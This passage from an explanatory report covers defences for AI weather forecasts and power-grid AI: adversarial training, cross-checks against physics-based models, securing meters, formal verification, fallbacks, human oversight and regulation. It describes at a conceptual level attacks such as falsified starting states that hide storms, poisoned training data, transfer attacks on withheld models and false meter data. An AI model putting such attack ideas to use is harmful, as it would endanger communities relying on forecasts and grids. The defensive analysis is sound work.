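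Weather centres can measure how much each satellite contributes, which the number of satellites doesn't show, by rerunning past forecasts without an instrument's data and comparing the errors. The same method might reveal tampering. If a storm disappears from the forecast only when the service includes one operator's readings, staff would have a reason to examine those readings. This proposal is untested, and it would take a lot of computing. The AI forecast itself takes little, but the service would have to repeat data assimilation for each operator it left out.

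Trusting an operator also doesn't guarantee that its data are sound. Somebody could break into a friendly country's ground station, and the service would then receive false readings from a source it had decided not to question.

### Training a model to resist attack

Adversarial training shows a model falsified inputs while it learns, together with the correct answers. Agah and colleagues write the aim as

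min over θ of [max over δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)]

θ stands for the model's parameters, *x* for an input, *y* for the correct answer, δ for the attacker's change and *L* for the model's error. Throughout training, the software repeatedly searches for the change that causes the largest error, then adjusts the parameters to reduce that error.

The search makes training take much more computing. If it takes ten steps for each batch of data, and each step needs about as much computing as an ordinary training step, training takes about eleven times as much computing. The model may also become less accurate on clean data. In the German wind forecast described earlier, adversarial training removed most of the error under attack but raised the error on clean data by almost a fifth, and the operator would have that larger error every day, even if no attack ever came.

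Adversarial training is harder to apply to weather forecasting than to image recognition, because a small difference in the atmosphere may decide whether a storm forms. An image model can safely learn to ignore a few stickers on a stop sign, since they never turn it into a different sign. Mahendran and colleagues therefore recommend adversarial training only for cases where a small change alters the forecast but shouldn't. To find those cases, developers would need to know how the real atmosphere would respond to the change, which they could perhaps estimate by running a physics-based model from the same altered starting conditions. Imgrund and colleagues didn't try adversarial training on GenCast, and expect it to be too expensive or to make the forecasts worse.

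As a more practical step, they recommend that developers test new models against known attacks as well as for accuracy. Mahendran and colleagues report that developers lack common benchmarks for evasion and poisoning attacks, so they depend on red-teaming, in which a team plays the attacker and looks for weaknesses. Red-teaming tests a model only against the methods the team thinks of.

### Withholding the model

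If developers stopped publishing their models, an attacker would have to work by slow trial and error or build an imitation. But secrecy would also hurt defenders, because national weather services use published models and outside researchers can't easily find the weaknesses of a model they can't examine. Developers also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

An attacker could use one of those copies to attack a secret model, if the two respond in similar ways. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) offers indirect evidence that they might. The researchers calculated small adjustments to GraphCast's starting state that made its forecasts of past weather more accurate for at least 33 days ahead. An attacker's calculation would be similar, but would aim to make forecasts worse. When the researchers gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather,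 another AI model, its forecasts also improved, but by less.

The result suggests that withholding a model would weaken an attack but not necessarily prevent it. But the comparison is imperfect, because some of the adjustments probably corrected real errors in the analysis, which would help any good model. A false pattern designed to exploit GraphCast's own faults might have much less effect on another model.

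Mahendran and colleagues also note that knowing how a model works is rarely enough to attack it, because an attacker usually still has to break into something to change its inputs. For a weather service that publishes its work on principle, protecting those inputs therefore seems a better first step than keeping the model secret.

### Comparing AI with physics-based forecasts

A weather service can check an AI forecast against one from a physics-based model. Imgrund and colleagues consider doing this only when the AI model predicts extreme weather, which would save computing on ordinary days. They point out that an attacker who removes a storm from the AI forecast would also prevent the check, because the forecast would no longer show extreme weather.

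Forecasters could address the objection about suppressed storms by running both models every time and comparing them, whatever either one predicts. ECMWF and NOAA already run both kinds routinely, so the comparison would add little work. It would reveal storms that only one model predicts. This defence works provided that the attack doesn't affect both models and that forecasters take the disagreement seriously.

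Forecasters may not take a disagreement between the models seriously, because the models often disagree when nobody has interfered. Imgrund and colleagues argue that a conflicting physics-based forecast wouldn't prove the AI model wrong, since AI models have sometimes predicted extreme events, such as Isaias, earlier and more accurately.

However, forecasters don't have to prove an attack to protect people from it. Take the town from the earlier example, which should evacuate when the risk of a storm is above 5%. The physics-based model gives 30%, and an attacker has lowered the AI forecast to 2%. If forecasters give both models equal weight, the combined risk is 16%, and the town evacuates. If they give the AI model 90% of the weight, the result is

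0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

and everyone stays. The protection therefore weakens as forecasters come to trust the AI model more, even if its record justifies that trust. Giving the physics-based model more weight has a cost as well, since the town will also evacuate on days when that model is the one that's wrong.

The comparison also fails if both models make the same mistake. ECMWF's two kinds of model start from the same analysis, so a false pattern in it reaches both. The results from GraphCast and Pangu-Weather suggest that part of the effect might carry over to other models, but both are AI models. Researchers could test this directly by giving the altered starting states from the GenCast experiment to a physics-based model and seeing how often the hidden storms reappear. They could then check whether the two forecasts differ more than on an ordinary day.

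Efforts to improve forecasts could also make AI and physics-based models less independent. In experiments with ECMWF's physics-based model, Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026) pulled its large-scale temperature and rotation patterns towards an AI forecast as it ran, and left the smaller scales to the physics. Their paper, *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, reports that storm track forecasts improved because the large-scale winds that steer storms became more accurate. Forecast storm intensity stayed close to that of the physics-based model alone.

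If an attacker had falsified the AI forecast, this hybrid might also send the storm to the wrong stretch of coast. The two tracks would then agree, and forecasters might take that as confirmation. Intensity would still be a partly independent check. A weather centre that adopted the method could keep at least one physics-based forecast free of AI input, which would require more computing but still give forecasters a separate track for comparison.

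Some people fear that physics-based weather models will disappear. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, argues that AI should complement older methods because the two rest on different assumptions, but warns that administrators may replace them to cut costs. Mukunda's opinion article *AI isn't built for the black swan era of bad weather* (2026) claims that weather services are already starting to retire physics-based models. ECMWF is not retiring its physics-based system, and its AI model still depends on it.

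### Securing the meters that matter most

A grid operator that secures enough meters can block the false data attacks Liu and colleagues described. In the town with three meters, securing two was enough. A mathematical proof supports this defence. The proof is stronger evidence than a simulation, but it depends on the simplified DC model.

The same reasoning gives a rough count of the meters a larger network would need to secure. The 300-bus test network has 1,122 meters and, in the DC model, 299 unknowns, one for each bus except the reference bus. Full protection therefore requires 299 independent secure meters, or 27% of the total. An operator could start with the meters around its most heavily loaded lines, but an attacker could still falsify the estimate elsewhere.

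Securing a meter means making its messages impossible to forge, protecting the device itself, or both. Encryption and authentication are well understood, although older equipment may not support them. Zibaeirad and colleagues consider such conventional measures essential but possibly insufficient against increasingly sophisticated attacks. Encryption and authentication don't help if somebody physically tampers with the meter, steals its digital keys or changes the readings inside the control room. The choice of which meters to secure also has to remain suitable when the network changes, because two meters that give independent information today may not do so after a line goes out of service.

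### Holding AI to the limits of the grid

Software can check an AI model's proposed dispatch against the grid's physical limits before anyone carries it out. Developers can also build those limits into the model. In the 2025 poisoning experiment by Agah and colleagues, the only design that stayed within the limits had them built in.

A dispatch should also withstand equipment failures, and checking this takes much more work. ERCOT's generators alone can fail in about 325 million groups of three. Agah and colleagues' 2024 review describes a method by Donti and colleagues that avoids testing every group. One part of the method searches for the cheapest dispatch, and another searches for the failures that would harm that dispatch most. The method repeatedly adjusts the dispatch to withstand the worst failures it finds.

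Donti and colleagues prepared a grid for up to three simultaneous failures in about 21 minutes on an ordinary laptop. That is fast enough for planning the next day but too slow for a dispatch that changes every five minutes. The resulting dispatch exceeded the grid's limits in a quarter to a third as many cases as a standard dispatch did. The method offers no guarantee, because its search can miss the worst combination of failures. Like the other checks on AI outputs, it depends on accurate meter readings.

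### Proving what a neural network will do

Formal verification tries to prove that a neural network's answer stays within a limit for every input in a given range, including inputs that nobody has tested. Suppose a very small network decides how much power the town with two lines should import, using the rule

imports = 150 + 0.8 × max(0, demand − 250)

The N-1 rule limits imports to 200 megawatts. Measured demand is 300, but the reading could be wrong by up to 20 in either direction. An engineer who tests the network at 280, 290, 300 and 310 gets imports of 174, 182, 190 and 198, all within the limit. A verifier calculates the range of imports for all readings from 280 to 320 and finds that the largest is 206, so the network fails. The verifier also identifies the reading that causes the failure.

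This is easy with one "max" in the formula, but each "max" can be on or off, so a network with 50 of them has 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, about a quadrillion. Verification software can rule out most of them in groups, but exact proofs still become slow on large networks. Faster methods calculate a range that is certain to contain every answer but may be too wide, so they sometimes fail to approve a safe network.

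In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) applied exact methods to neural networks that judge whether a power grid is secure. The methods could prove that some ranges of inputs always got the same verdict, and could find inputs that fooled the neural network. The test grids had 9, 14 and 162 buses, whereas real grids have thousands. Parker's search for bad inputs on a 14-bus grid, described earlier, is a weaker check, because a search that finds nothing does not prove that the neural network is safe.

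The US National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) uses formal methods in its work on grid AI. NLR's *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* describes a test facility that simulates power equipment and the computer networks that control it. NLR researchers also use red-teaming to look for weaknesses in AI models for detecting attacks on groups of small generators. These are research projects, and NLR's description doesn't include results.

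A proof also covers only the range of inputs that the engineer chose. If an attacker can lower the town's demand reading by 60 megawatts, a proof for errors of up to 20 megawatts doesn't apply. The engineer has to judge how far an attacker could plausibly shift the reading, and the proof can't show whether that judgement was right.

### Practising against an adversary

Developers can also use adversarial training on agents that control the grid. Zeng and colleagues tested it on agents that adjust customers' electricity use when supply is tight, according to Agah and colleagues. At first, the agents were vulnerable to false inputs. The researchers then had one agent at a time act as an attacker and try to increase the losses while the others tried to reduce them. After this training, the agents coped better with attacks. Training against line failures had also helped the agent that Pan and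 colleagues developed.

Both tests took place in simulators, and an agent may improve only against the opponents it trained against. In the 2026 study of voltage control, the attack that lowered the agent's score the most was not the one that caused the most voltage violations. An agent trained only against the first attack could therefore score better without making the grid much safer.

### Going back to older tools

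Operators can keep conventional software ready in case the AI fails. CISA advises them to set thresholds at which a system returns to non-AI tools, and to have emergency plans that include ways to bypass the AI. Hydro-Québec runs two older demand models alongside its neural network. The best practical evidence for a fallback comes from Ukraine in 2015, when operators restored power manually.

A forecast that an attacker has shifted by a plausible amount may never cross the threshold that triggers the fallback. The older tool may also use the same false temperatures or meter readings, in which case switching to it does not help. An attacker could cause obvious errors to force staff onto a slower tool at a busy time. The operator also has to pay for two systems and keep people who know how to use both.

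### What people can notice

CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of industrial equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. How much this helps depends on which errors that person can notice. People may catch obvious ones, such as an unrealistic hurricane or a battery that charges at peak demand. But no forecaster could notice tiny changes spread across millions of values in a weather analysis, and a power grid operator would probably not question a demand forecast that is 3% too low.

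People also need time to check what a model produces. Forecasters followed Isaias for about a week, which gave them many chances to compare the models with satellite images and aircraft measurements. They have much less time for a thunderstorm. The Texas grid operator sends new instructions to power plants every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If a person spent 30 seconds checking each set, it would take almost two and a half hours a day, and 30 seconds isn't enough to examine the output of hundreds of plants. CISA warns that when AI directly influences how a system is controlled, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

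Trust in a system that is usually right weakens the check further. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simple flight simulation a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and did worse at monitoring than people without it. They also followed its wrong advice when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The participants weren't professional forecasters or grid operators, who might do better. But the professional operators in Ohio in 2003 took the lack of alarms from their software as a sign that the grid was fine.

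CISA expects this problem to grow because people who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment without it. The agency recommends regular training, including practice checking AI outputs against other sensors. In a control room, this could mean comparing a demand forecast with metered demand or phoning a power plant. CISA doesn't cite measurements of how fast skills decline or how well such training preserves them.

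Explanations of an AI forecast could help people judge it, for example by showing which parts of the input map influenced it most. Mahendran and colleagues recommend that weather services adopt and evaluate such methods, but warn that a tiny change to the input can completely alter the explanation while the forecast stays the same. An attacker could also change the forecast without changing the explanation, which would falsely reassure staff who checked it. CISA calls it an open question whether these techniques are good enough for industrial control.

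### Which rules are binding

The table separates legal duties from advice, as of October 2026.

| Document | Whom it covers | What it asks for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Providers of high-risk AI, including some AI in electricity supply | Human oversight, accuracy, and protection against poisoned data and adversarial inputs | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
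| North American reliability standards | Owners and operators of the main power grid | Cybersecurity, reliable data and working alarms, whatever software they use | Binding now |
| Guidance by CISA and partners | Operators of critical infrastructure | Human involvement, testing and fallback tools for AI | Voluntary |
| White paper for ECMWF | Weather services that use AI | Codes of conduct on security and human oversight | Voluntary |

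Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, detect anomalies, and override or stop it. The article also mentions the tendency to rely on AI too much. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and inputs designed to mislead a model.

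The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI "intended to be used as safety components" in the supply of electricity. This doesn't cover all AI on a grid. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. A classifier that warns operators of instability might qualify. A demand forecast used to schedule power plants might not, even though a false forecast could leave a grid short of power.

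Providers and grid operators also have more time than the Act originally gave them. Its duties for electricity supply were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Electricity supply falls under the earlier date. European grid operators already have binding cybersecurity duties under the NIS2 Directive, but these cover their networks and information systems in general.

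The Act gives weather warnings less protection. Mahendran and colleagues write that it "does not regulate weather forecasting in particular", because issuing warnings is a matter for sovereign states. This is their reading, not an official interpretation by ECMWF or the EU, but it fits the Act's list of high-risk uses, which doesn't mention weather forecasts. An AI model used to help decide whether to evacuate a city could therefore be subject to fewer requirements under the Act than one used to protect a substation.

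To fill the gap, Mahendran and colleagues propose that weather services adopt voluntary codes of conduct based on the Act's requirements for security and human oversight. They also suggest outside audits and open communication about attempted attacks. Weather services could adopt these measures without a new law, but nobody could penalise a service for not adopting them.

CISA's guidance is the most specific of these documents on how to run AI in a control room. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote it, and following it is voluntary. It says AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. It also recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent connection back in. This would make it harder for an attacker to reach the equipment through the AI, though false data could still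 make the AI's output wrong.

Utilities could make parts of this advice binding on suppliers by writing them into purchase contracts. CISA encourages operators to require suppliers to disclose where their products contain AI and to report signs that the AI can give improper advice. It also wants operators to be able to switch AI features off. A utility can enforce these terms once they are in a contract, even though no regulator requires them.

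In North America, NERC writes the binding reliability standards, which the federal energy regulator approves and can enforce with fines. They aren't specific to AI, but several apply to the weaknesses described earlier. TOP-010 requires operators to have a monitor that alerts staff when their alarm software has failed, which FirstEnergy lacked in 2003. CIP-012 requires them to protect real-time data sent between control centres, but it doesn't cover the link from a substation meter to the control centre, where an attacker could also inject false data.

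NERC has presented AI partly as an opportunity. When the US Department of Energy asked for views on the technology in 2024, NERC discussed AI's potential benefits for grid reliability. NERC's comments created no duties for anyone.

NERC's authority also doesn't extend to the local networks that supply most neighbourhoods. The legal definition it cites covers the main transmission network and the power plants needed to keep it reliable, but excludes local distribution facilities. Researchers have used local networks to test several of the AI tools described earlier, including agents that control voltage and language models that approve solar output. In the United States, the rules for these networks are mostly up to the states.
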